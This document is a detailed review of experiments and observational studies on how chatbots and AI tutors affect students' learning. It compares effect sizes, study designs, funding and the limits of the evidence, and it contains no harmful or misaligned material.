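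The experiment took place in one school, in one subject, with a 2023 model, while chatbots were still a novelty. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, described another limit in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*: "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering." The GPT Tutor group's lack of exam gains therefore doesn't prove that a better tutor couldn't help.

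The exam also came directly after practice. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, rereading, the easier way to study, produced the best results after five minutes and the worst after a week. GPT Base made practice easier but lowered scores even on an immediate test, so a later exam might have shown a larger loss. Or ordinary revision might have erased the difference within a few days.

### American undergraduates and an unfamiliar topic

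*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result among undergraduates at Middlebury College, and this study did test students again after a week. Contractor and Reyes recruited 211 students in spring 2025 for "a study on learning", without mentioning AI. Each student got one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words.

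All the students received a short introductory text and could search the web. About half could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their computers. Roughly two-thirds of this group used it. All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. A week later, 205 of them returned, unaware that they would be tested again. They answered ten questions and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help.

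In the October 2026 version of the paper, access to AI raised scores on the first test by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD), from a base of 56.3%. After a week the gain was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The tests were short, so these gains equal about a third of a question out of five and four-tenths of a question out of ten.

Cheating may have inflated the first gain. By their own later admission, students with access to AI were 9.6 percentage points more likely to break the rule against using outside help on the first test. Excluding the students who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. But excluding people for something they did after the experiment began can also distort the comparison, so the true gain could be higher. No one broke the rules on the second test, so cheating did not affect its result, though that result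 is less certain.

Contractor and Reyes think students learned more because AI changed how they spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 of the 35 minutes, but students with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Students with AI also enjoyed the task more, though that result is not quite statistically significant. More than half of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and 29% asked it to draft text.

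The fixed time is a strength of the experiment, but it also limits the conclusions the experiment can support. Students had no reason to leave early, so they used whatever time AI saved them to keep working. At home they might stop sooner instead, and Contractor and Reyes explicitly decline to conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning.

These students estimated AI's effect on their scores more accurately than the Turkish students did, at least after trying it. Those with access guessed that it had raised their second score by 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Those without access thought AI would have given them an extra 25.5 points.

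### What changed between July and October

The October text revises a discussion paper that Contractor and Reyes issued in July 2026. Both versions describe the same 211 students and the same two sessions, but several results differ.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the first test | 6.7 points (0.27 SD) | 7.2 points (0.28 SD) |
| Gain a week later | 5.1 points | 3.9 points (0.21 SD) |
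| Share of the first gain that remained | 76% | 54% |
| Quality of essays written with AI allowed | Little change | Up 0.34 SD |
| Unaided essays a week later | Better style and relevance | Up 0.24 SD overall (p = 0.083); better style and use of evidence |
| AI users who worked with it, mainly for explanations | 49% | 61% |
| AI users who had it do the work | 32% | 9%, plus 27% who did both |

The summary changed along with the estimates, from gains that "persist one week later" in July to "a smaller gain persists" in October. The difference between 5.1 and 3.9 points is only about half a standard error, too small to change conclusions about AI, but it shows how much the estimate depends on choices made after the experiment ended. The essay results changed more. In July, AI barely improved the essays students wrote with it, and in October it improved them substantially. Each essay's score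 is the average of ratings by people and by an AI model, which might favor AI-written prose, although that can't affect the scores of essays written without AI.

The July introduction also suggested that AI might widen gaps, because stronger students seemed to gain more. The October introduction drops this suggestion.

The most quotable October finding is that gains faded for students who had AI write for them. Their test scores were at first 0.29 SD above those of students without AI, but a week later were 0.24 SD below. Their essays went from 1.5 SD above to 0.14 SD below. But these students were only 9% of the AI users, or about six people. The later test score difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the six chose how to use AI, so they may have cared less about the topic. The drop in essay quality is significant, but much of it was inevitable because ChatGPT had written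 most of the first essay and none of the second.

The 61% who mostly had AI explain things kept an advantage of 0.24 SD on the second test (p = 0.095). Those who did both kept an advantage of 0.28 SD, though this estimate is even less certain, so mixing the two kinds of use did no visible harm. Both versions of the study are working papers that have not passed peer review.

### Programmers learning a new tool

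Programmers constantly have to learn new tools. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Trio helps a program do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran.

Half of the programmers had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone had at most 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about in advance. Its 14 questions covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. The quiz left out writing code so that syntax errors wouldn't lower anyone's score.

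The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin and ran the fellowship that supported Shen. Both the paper and the summary report the gap as 17%, but it is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's average. The effect is 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could easily explain that difference.

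An effect of 0.74 SD would be very large for an education program. But with 26 people per group, only differences above roughly 0.55 SD reach statistical significance, so the figure may well be inflated. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The result may therefore apply more to experienced people under time pressure than to beginners.

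Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. The four who had the AI assistant write all their code finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code. They took 31 minutes and had the lowest average, 24%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Two had the assistant write code and then questioned it until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. Groups of two to seven people amount to case studies, but they suggest that spending longer with AI does not prevent low scores if people spend that time getting it to fix their code.

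Shen and Tamkin posted *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* as a preprint on 28 January 2026 and revised it four days later. The 2026 program of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper, which suggests it has been through some form of review.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

In an April preprint, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also makes people quit sooner. Theirs is the largest of the newer studies and has the simplest design of the four. In three short experiments, 1,222 American adults recruited online solved a series of problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

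GPT-5 had the solution to each problem in advance, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". They received a flat fee and knew there was no penalty for wrong answers. They could press a button to skip a problem, and Liu and colleagues used skipping to measure persistence.

In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in this comparison. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and solving three was trivial with AI. By the end, they had removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. As a result, many weak solvers were removed from the group without AI, while similar people stayed in the AI group.

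The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The people without AI also got a sidebar of worked examples that later disappeared, in case the change of screen was itself unsettling. Among 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the problems and the others 77%, a loss of 0.20 SD. Skip rates were 10% and 7%, which is not a significant difference. In a third experiment, 168 people answered SAT reading questions, and the loss was larger: the AI group got 76% right and the others 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions, 8% against 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

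The evidence that AI lowers unaided performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers persistence, although persistence comes first in the paper's title. Skipping a fraction problem after losing access to AI, with no payment for solving it, is also weak evidence about a person's character. Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments test neither.

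In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Those who asked for hints could have been more able or more motivated to begin with, so asking for hints may not explain the difference. The 12% who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%, far more than the 77% in the group that never had it. The AI can't have helped people who didn't use it, so they must have been more able or more motivated from the start, even though the groups' scores on the easy opening test were similar.

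### Why the results point in different directions

| | Work done with AI | What participants had at stake | Time until unaided test | Effect on unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Math problems | Grades, for practice and exam | Same session | −0.2 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes, October version | Learning a topic, writing an essay | Prize tickets, for test answers and essays | Same session | +0.28 SD |
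| | | | One week | +0.21 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | Coding with a new library | Instructions to be fast | Same session | −0.74 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | Flat fee | Same session | −0.20 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading questions | Flat fee | Same session | −0.42 SD |

Delayed testing can't explain why the studies found opposite effects, because the Middlebury students were already ahead on the first test. Delayed tests also don't reliably favor AI. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed a lasting loss.

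The model and the time limit don't explain the difference in results either. Shen and Tamkin's study and Contractor and Reyes's study both used GPT-4o, allowed 35 minutes, and gave people unfamiliar material. But the goals differed. The Middlebury students were told that their main task was to learn and could win money for correct test answers, while the programmers were told to hurry. Time pressure does matter in another way, because people who can stop when the work is done may use AI to stop sooner. In the Chinese school records, the losses were largest among the students who finished their homework fastest.

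Incentives probably explain some of the gap, but the experiments' results don't consistently match their incentives. In the Turkish experiment, the exam counted toward grades, which should have encouraged students to learn. But the practice problems also counted, so students benefited immediately from copying answers. At Middlebury, a good essay also earned tickets, yet most AI users didn't have ChatGPT do all the writing.

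The best explanation is how closely the test matched the work the AI had done. In the Turkish school and in the fraction experiments, people had to do alone exactly what the chatbot had been doing for them, and those without AI had just practiced it. The Middlebury test used multiple-choice questions to cover facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain. It did not test drafting sentences, the work the chatbot had taken over. The programmers' quiz fell in between, since it covered both concepts and finding errors. The gap was widest on finding errors, and the programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own.

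The second Middlebury essay fits this account poorly. Students who had practiced writing less should have written worse a week later, but if anything they wrote better. Perhaps an essay on carbon capture depends more on knowing the subject than on 35 minutes of writing practice. No experiment has varied only the task, so the account remains a guess, though a well-supported one.

Differences between participants may matter too. Middlebury students have high test scores, and more than 80% of them already used AI. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 trial by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. People who already know a field can recognize what is worth learning from a draft.

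### A tutor or a ghostwriter

Contractor and Reyes describe the choice with a small economic model in which a student divides effort between research and writing. Both produce knowledge, and writing also produces the essay that earns the grade. If AI explains things, each minute of research yields more knowledge, so research becomes more worthwhile. If AI writes the essay, the student's effort no longer improves the grade, so a student who cares mainly about the grade will put in less. The same chatbot can therefore help some students and hurt others, depending on how much they value the knowledge itself.

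The non-users in the fraction experiment show why comparing people who chose different ways of using AI can't test this properly. In a fair test, everyone gets the same AI and is randomly assigned a way to use it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In one of them, students who had used GPT Tutor scored 0.18 SD higher on the exam than students who had used GPT Base.

Three of the other five also raised later test scores, according to the 2026 studies that tested them. Hou and colleagues led learners through a fixed sequence of prompts and measured a gain of 0.78 SD, which is large enough that the study should be repeated. Gallegos gave learners written guidance on using AI and found a gain of 0.22 SD. Kreijkes and colleagues required pupils to take notes as well as use the AI and found gains of 0.13 to 0.14 SD.

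The remaining two studies found no benefit. Students who used a tutor that Bassner and colleagues designed to guide them knew no more afterward than students who used ordinary ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues also tried written guidance, which persuaded students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. So experiments support the advice to use AI as a tutor, but the gains are mostly modest. A school that only hands out a page of advice may change students' habits without improving their learning.

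### Replication

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have directly repeated any of the four experiments. The two Middlebury papers analyze the same experiment, and the journal version of the Turkish study reports the original experiment after review.

Liu and colleagues came closest to a replication when they repeated their own fraction experiment with a better design. People again solved fewer problems after losing the AI, but the effect shrank from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Correcting the unfair exclusions must explain some of the drop. The remaining loss is almost the same size as the one in the Turkish classrooms, even though this experiment took place in a different country and used adults instead of teenagers and a much newer model. This similarity gives the Turkish result some support, but repeating the study in another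 school, with an exam a few weeks later, would be a much stronger test.

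## Trials of AI tutors designed for teaching

The Turkish students who practised with GPT Tutor did about as well on their exams as students without AI. Most other trials of AI tutors report gains, often between 0.2 and 0.35 SD, which is large for education. But several of these trials also gave the AI group extra lessons, human supervision or a redesigned course. In a two-year trial in ordinary American schools, the gain was less than 0.1 SD.

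### How hints are supposed to work

Developers usually build AI tutors much as the Turkish team built GPT Tutor, by instructing a general-purpose model to give hints and withhold answers. Students should then do most of the recalling and reasoning themselves, and get help only when they are stuck.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built NUMI, a mathematics practice platform, for an experiment described in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. A student who doesn't know how to begin a problem can click a help button. NUMI then offers two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a common misunderstanding. After the student chooses, NUMI explains which step is right and sends the student back to the problem. The button disappears until the student has attempted two more questions, so students can't click through a whole exercise.

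### A physics lesson at home

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared their AI tutor with a strong alternative, a class where students solve problems together and get feedback. In the autumn of 2023, 194 Harvard undergraduates took two physics lessons in consecutive weeks, one with the tutor at home and one in class, in random order. Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and feedback notes that he planned to use in class, according to the broadcaster KQED. On tests straight after the lessons, students gained roughly twice as much from the tutor, according to a summary by Oreopoulos and Low (2026) in *One Click Away*. Students also needed less time with the tutor.

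Every student tried both methods, so differences in ability can't explain the result. But students at home also worked alone and at their own speed. A class that moves together is too fast for some students and too slow for others, so self-pacing may account for part of the gain. To test this, the team would have needed a group that did the same exercises at home with written feedback and no AI.

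The study has passed peer review. Kestin and colleagues conclude that it makes "a compelling case" for broad adoption, but two lessons and an immediate test are limited evidence for that conclusion. Their more modest practical proposal is to use AI to introduce new material, so that class time is free for harder problems and group work (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

### Extra lessons in Nigeria

The comparison was less even in Benin City, Nigeria, where the World Bank tested an after-school English program in mid-2024. About half of the eligible students, typically aged 15, at nine public schools volunteered, and a lottery gave some of them places in twelve 90-minute sessions. Those students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot then running on GPT-4, using prompts that told it to act as a tutor. Teachers walked around and kept them on task. The other volunteers got no program.

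De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, report a gain of 0.31 SD. The test combined English with questions about AI and digital skills, and students in the program had an obvious advantage on those questions because it had introduced them to AI. The gain was about 0.24 SD in English alone and 0.21 SD on the school's own English exam. The exam result is the most convincing of the three because the exam covered much more than the program did. Contractor and Reyes leave the 0.31 figure out of their survey of experiments because it includes skills the program taught directly. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, by Gabriel Demombynes, a manager at the bank, still uses the 0.31 figure as the benchmark for what AI tutoring can achieve.

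Even the English gain may have had little to do with the AI. The program offered up to 18 extra hours of supervised English practice, which could raise scores with a textbook too, and the trial had no comparison group that practiced for the same hours without AI.

Many students also missed the final test (36% of the lottery winners and 50% of the losers). To check how much this could matter, De Simone and colleagues removed the best or the worst scorers from the group with fewer dropouts, and the effect stayed positive. It is more troubling that the effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 when one large school, with a third of the students, is left out. They attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and doesn't systematically shrink it. The program may therefore have worked much better in that school than in the others.

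The paper projects that a full school year of the program would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that every session adds as much as the one before. This is hard to believe, because human tutoring programs raise scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average.

The paper has not passed peer review. Two World Bank reviewers, San Martin and Sajid (2025), reran its code and reproduced every table and figure. The published results therefore follow from the data, but nobody has repeated the trial.

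### AI inside ordinary courses

A trial in Sierra Leone tested an AI tutor without adding lesson time. Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026), in *Teaching with Gemini*, randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in 12 schools to either keep their usual lessons or spend half of them using Gemini's Guided Learning mode for eight weeks. This mode mostly uses questions, and only 2% of its messages gave a direct solution. Students worked in pairs, while teachers introduced each lesson and led a discussion at the end.

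The AI classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained the most. The AI classes also got computers or tablets and a new lesson structure, and the effects of these can't be separated from the effect of the chatbot. All the teachers had the same training, so training can't explain the gain.

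In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) reported the largest university trial, in which instructors decided what to build with AI. The trial enrolled 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned instructors to introduce their AI designs immediately or wait a term. Compared with earlier years, scores on supervised exams without AI improved by 0.26 to 0.32 SD more in the classes with AI than in the others. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on the Turkish experiment and have now reported both harm and benefit.

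Li and colleagues preregistered the trial but later dropped ten class-terms (one class in one term) from the exam analysis because students could have used AI during the assessments. The exclusion is sensible because those scores would measure assisted performance, but a reader can't be sure they would have made the same choice if it had weakened the result. The designs also ranged from practice tutors to simulated business clients, and the trial was too small to show which ones helped. Redesigning a course may also improve it even without AI. Li and colleagues contrast their result with a 2026 university trial by Jing Liu and colleagues, in which a centrally designed tutor had a negative effect. They believe instructors' knowledge of their own classes explains the difference, but no trial has tested this by randomly assigning who designs the tutor.

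### Human tutors behind the screen

In some trials, a person checks the AI's messages before the student sees them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. Eedi runs a mathematics practice platform, and LearnLM is a model trained for teaching. The platform offered help whenever a student got the first question in a unit wrong. The trial randomly assigned 91 students to receive prewritten hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. It also randomly assigned each chat to have a human tutor either write the messages or check messages drafted by LearnLM.

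| Share of students answering correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors is 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4. Most of that range favours LearnLM, but it includes zero, so the human tutors may have been just as good. The team calls the trial exploratory and has published it only as a preprint.

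The human tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, and they found only five factual errors. They altered the rest, nearly one message in four, most often because of pacing, which was the reason for 44% of the edits. LearnLM kept asking students to explain themselves after the students had lost patience, and one tutor said that some "lost complete interest in the question". The trial can't show how those students would have done without a human tutor to step in.

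The AI has an even smaller role in Tutor CoPilot, where it suggests replies to a human tutor during a live session and never addresses the student. Rose Wang and colleagues randomly gave the tool to some tutors. Every student still had a human tutor, so the comparison measures what the AI's advice added. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, according to Oreopoulos and Low. Oreopoulos and colleagues note that the gains were especially large for students of initially lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The trial is good evidence for using AI to coach inexperienced tutors, but it doesn't show what happens when students use AI alone.

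*StudentBench* (2026), a preprint, compares AI with human tutors directly. Among 2,383 people practising for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, AI tutoring and expert human tutoring produced equivalent gains. One AI tutor did so at a cost of about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for the human tutors. However, GRE candidates generally want a higher score, a goal many schoolchildren don't have.

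The same caution applies to any trial with volunteers. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the result applies to people who wanted the program. The Hechinger Report raised this point about a 2026 trial in Taiwan, where students had volunteered for a programming course and many were highly motivated.

### Two years with Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low tested the effect of schools giving ordinary students an AI tutor and letting them decide how much to use it. From 2024 to 2026, they followed students at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in mathematics and attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, the sessions used Khan Academy's exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving answers. The other grades continued as before, often with other practice software.

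The program raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year and 0.08 in the second year. Students practised for an extra 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy. An earlier study of the same exercises without AI suggests that this much practice would produce a similar gain on its own, so the AI may have added nothing.

Khanmigo had little opportunity to help. Of the second-year students whose records Oreopoulos and Low could match, 96% tried it at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

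These students had free access, time set aside in the school day and a teacher in the room. Students at home have less structure, so they could easily use a tutor even less. But the program cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. A small gain may be worthwhile at that price, although a school might get the same gain from the exercises alone.

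The result is still incomplete. Oreopoulos and Low registered the state mathematics test as a second main outcome and have yet to report it.

### What the AI itself adds

The NUMI experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the AI tutor. In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district to use NUMI with or without its AI tutor for one class period. All students had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions. Half of them had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, which was meant to give them a reason to seek help.

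Without the rule, the AI made almost no difference on a test a week later. With it, students who had the AI scored about 3 percentage points (roughly 0.06 SD) higher on the question that matched their first exercise. This result is only marginally significant and is the most favourable of several comparisons. Students with the AI attempted fewer questions but needed fewer tries to recover from a mistake. The rule on its own made students practise much more without improving their later scores.

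NUMI's tutor combined hints, walkthroughs and explanations, so even this experiment can't show which of them mattered. To isolate the effect of withholding answers, researchers would need two tutors that are identical except that one gives the solution on request. GPT Tutor and GPT Base came close to this, but GPT Tutor also had the teachers' solutions.

One experiment did isolate a related idea, that students should struggle alone before getting help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, gave university students an economics text to study for a test. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, some only after ten minutes of reading, and some not at all. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. Making students wait evidently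 doesn't always help, perhaps because asking a question is most useful at the moment a student is confused. But these students had an incentive to do well on the test, and might have behaved differently with homework they only wanted to finish.

### Who ran the trials and who paid

Developers have a stake in the results of their own trials. They can choose favourable schools, write tests that resemble their product's exercises, or publish only the trials that go well. Preregistration, outside test-writers and independent evaluators each reduce some of these risks.

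*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, a British tutoring platform. Medly paid an outside evaluator, the firm WhatWorked Education, to run the trial. For four weeks, science students aged about 13 to 15 spent about 30 minutes a week either using Medly or revising the same topic by themselves. The Medly group did 0.33 standard deviations better.

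The equal time and random assignment are strengths. But 31% of the students did not take the final test, and the schools were already using Medly. Medly trains students to write exam answers, and the test consisted of exam-style questions. An AI marked the tests and the class teachers checked the marks, with no independent blind marking. Harrison and colleagues admit most of these weaknesses and call the finding preliminary. They also state that they have no other connection with Medly.

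| Trial | Comparison | Main effect | Who ran it and who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | Active-learning class | About twice the gain | Harvard researchers, using their own tutor |
| De Simone and colleagues | No after-school program | 0.24 SD in English | World Bank staff, with Mastercard Foundation money |
| LearnLM team and Eedi | Human tutor alone | 5.5 points, uncertain | The two developers |
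| LearnLM team and Fab AI | Usual mathematics lessons | 0.26 SD | The developer and a partner, with an outside test-writer |
| Li and colleagues | Courses without the new AI | 0.26 to 0.32 SD | University researchers, who built one platform with Google |
| Harrison and colleagues | Revising alone | 0.33 SD | Outside evaluators, paid by Medly |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Usual remedial sessions | 0.06 to 0.08 SD | Outside researchers, with foundation and public money |
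| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Same platform without AI | About 3 points on one question | University researchers, using their own platform, with foundation and public money |

The smallest effects come from the two Tennessee trials, which no AI company funded. Funding is only one possible explanation, because those trials also had either the least motivated students or the strictest comparison. The Harvard and 19-university teams reported large effects in trials that no company ran. Apart from the Harvard study, everything in the table is a preprint, working paper or company report.

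Google's Sierra Leone trial had better safeguards than most company research. The team preregistered its plan, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used AI. But outsiders cannot recheck the analysis, because the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists the data as unavailable. The technical report postpones extensive interpretation until more trials are finished, but the company's announcement, Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, claimed that this and another study demonstrate a "positive profound effect".

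Developers also have a reasonable case for doing this research. They can compare many versions of a tutor quickly and see every message, while outsiders usually need their permission to see any. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), written by tutor builders, describes using AI to rate tutoring conversations but argues that only students' performance can establish whether a tutor works. Harrison and colleagues point out that a product may change substantially before a conventional trial is published, and they recommend repeating short randomized trials with each new version. Google updated Gemini during the Sierra Leone trial.

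Studies done with a developer's cooperation can also produce results unflattering to the developer. Khan Academy supplied the message records that showed how little students used Khanmigo, and its leaders acknowledged in 2026 that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but there was no detectable increase in messages. It has since redesigned the product so that Khanmigo is active throughout practice, but this version reached schools only after the trial had ended.

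## Records and surveys of students who use AI by choice

Outside experiments, most students choose their own chatbot, start when they like and use it at home, where nobody sees what they ask. Researchers have studied them through exam records, logs from a learning platform and questionnaires. The exam records and the logs both suggest that students who let AI do their homework learn less. The best-known estimate, an exam loss of about a fifth, comes from one Chinese county and may well be too high.

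### Nine schools in central China

Strömberg and colleagues studied an unnamed county of more than a million people, with annual economic output of just under $6,000 per person. In late June 2025, the local education bureau surveyed students in grades 7 to 12 at five junior and four senior high schools. Teachers sent the questionnaire to their classes through a messaging app, and more than 96% of students gave a valid response. Students reported when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. About 80% had started by then, mostly with Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

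The bureau also supplied up to 30 months of scores from monthly closed-book exams and, for about 18,000 of the students, 20 months of homework records. Students opened and submitted their weekend homework on a digital platform, so the researchers could measure the time between the two. That time includes any breaks, but it should still reveal a large change in how long students work.

### How difference-in-differences works

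Because difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed, neither a weaker starting point nor a harder exam in June can distort the result. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | December | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who start using AI in January | 102 | 85 | −17 |
| Students who never use AI | 98 | 101 | +3 |

The estimated effect of AI is −17 − 3 = −20 points. This assumes that the AI users would have gained 3 points without AI, as the non-users did, which nobody can observe. If the AI users would instead have lost 5 points without AI, the true effect is −12 points.

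Students in the county started in different months, so Strömberg and colleagues repeated the calculation for each starting month. For students who started in month g, the effect in a later month t is

effect(g, t) = (their average change from month g − 1 to month t) − (the average change of never-users over the same months).

They then averaged these effects. An older method puts everyone into a single regression, which in effect uses some early starters as the comparison group for later ones. If the early starters' scores are still falling, this comparison understates the loss. The older method gives an average exam loss of 10% in this county, and the newer one gives 13%.

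The method is more believable if the two groups' scores moved together before one group started using AI. In the ten months before that, future AI users scored within about 0.2% of students who never used it, and the gap barely changed.

### Better homework, worse exams

AI users earned their 18% higher homework scores in less time, with the average per assignment dropping from 64 minutes to 45. The 20% fall in their monthly exam scores built up over about six months and then levelled off. (All these percentages are relative to the average score of students not yet using AI.)

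Scores fell more for heavier users, by 30% for students who reported five or more hours of AI use a week, compared with 5% for those who reported at most an hour. The loss was also larger in junior high school (24%) than in senior high school (17%), and larger for the top third of students (24%) than for the bottom third (16%). The average loss was largest in politics, geography and other social sciences, at 27%, compared with only 9% in Chinese. Most experiments have tested mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects where students lose most.

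Strömberg and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to homework outsourcing. They can't see students' chats, so they infer outsourcing from how quickly students finish their assignments. Students without AI almost always averaged at least 50 minutes per assignment. The researchers therefore count an AI user who averages less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and one who averages less than 45 as outsourcing fully.

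By this definition, 58% of AI users outsourced their homework. The share was 81% among those who had used AI for more than five months, and people usually quote this higher figure. The students who outsourced their homework finished it quickly and had very high homework scores but very low exam scores. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well on exams as non-users who took equally long, and scored higher on homework.

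That last result doesn't establish that AI is harmless to students who keep working, because students chose how long to work. Those who kept working may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to study. Their exam scores before AI were about average, so they weren't simply the best students. Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal, and they doubt that making everyone spend longer on homework would be enough to make up the loss.

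In one chart, AI users who spent 75 minutes on homework had the highest exam scores of all, which some readers saw as good news. Strömberg explained in an email quoted in *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay that opposes AI in schools, that only 20 AI users had ever taken that long, each in a single month. The essay misleadingly presents its title figure, 50%, as the share of all students who fully outsourced their homework. That figure covers only AI users with more than five months' experience. Among all AI users, the share was 34%.

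### The entrance exams

China's high-school and college entrance exams largely decide which schools and universities students can attend. The study's most alarming numbers, losses of 24% and 18% on these exams, apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. Few students had started that early, because AI use in the county stayed low throughout 2023.

| Exam | Average loss, all AI users | Larger figure | Students the larger figure describes |
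|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly exams | 13% | 20% | 6 to 10 months after starting |
| High-school entrance exam | 7% | 24% | At least 24 months after starting |
| College entrance exam | 7% | 18% | At least 24 months after starting |

The larger figures are not averages, but they are easy to mistake for them. *The 50 Percent Problem* first presents 24% and 18% as falls in overall student performance, and describes them correctly only later.

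A slow build-up makes sense because the entrance exams cover several years of material, and a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of that material before then. If the early starters' results are right, the average loss will grow as more students pass two years of AI use.

The evidence is weaker for the entrance exams than for the monthly exams, because students take each entrance exam once and have no earlier score on it for comparison. Strömberg and colleagues used each student's last monthly exam before AI as the starting point. When they instead adjusted for earlier scores in an ordinary regression, the average loss was 5% to 6%, and the early starters' losses were 23% and 14%. The 18% for the college exam is therefore the higher of two reasonable estimates.

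### Starting dates from before ChatGPT

The calculation depends on when each student started using AI, which the students reported from memory in June 2025. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for their AI tools, but the researchers don't know how many did.

Strömberg and colleagues have a sensible reply to the concern that students named slightly wrong dates. If the dates were too late, exam scores would have started falling before them, and they did not fall early. Dates that were too early, perhaps because students registered long before they used the tool much, would make the loss appear to build up more slowly but would not change its eventual size.

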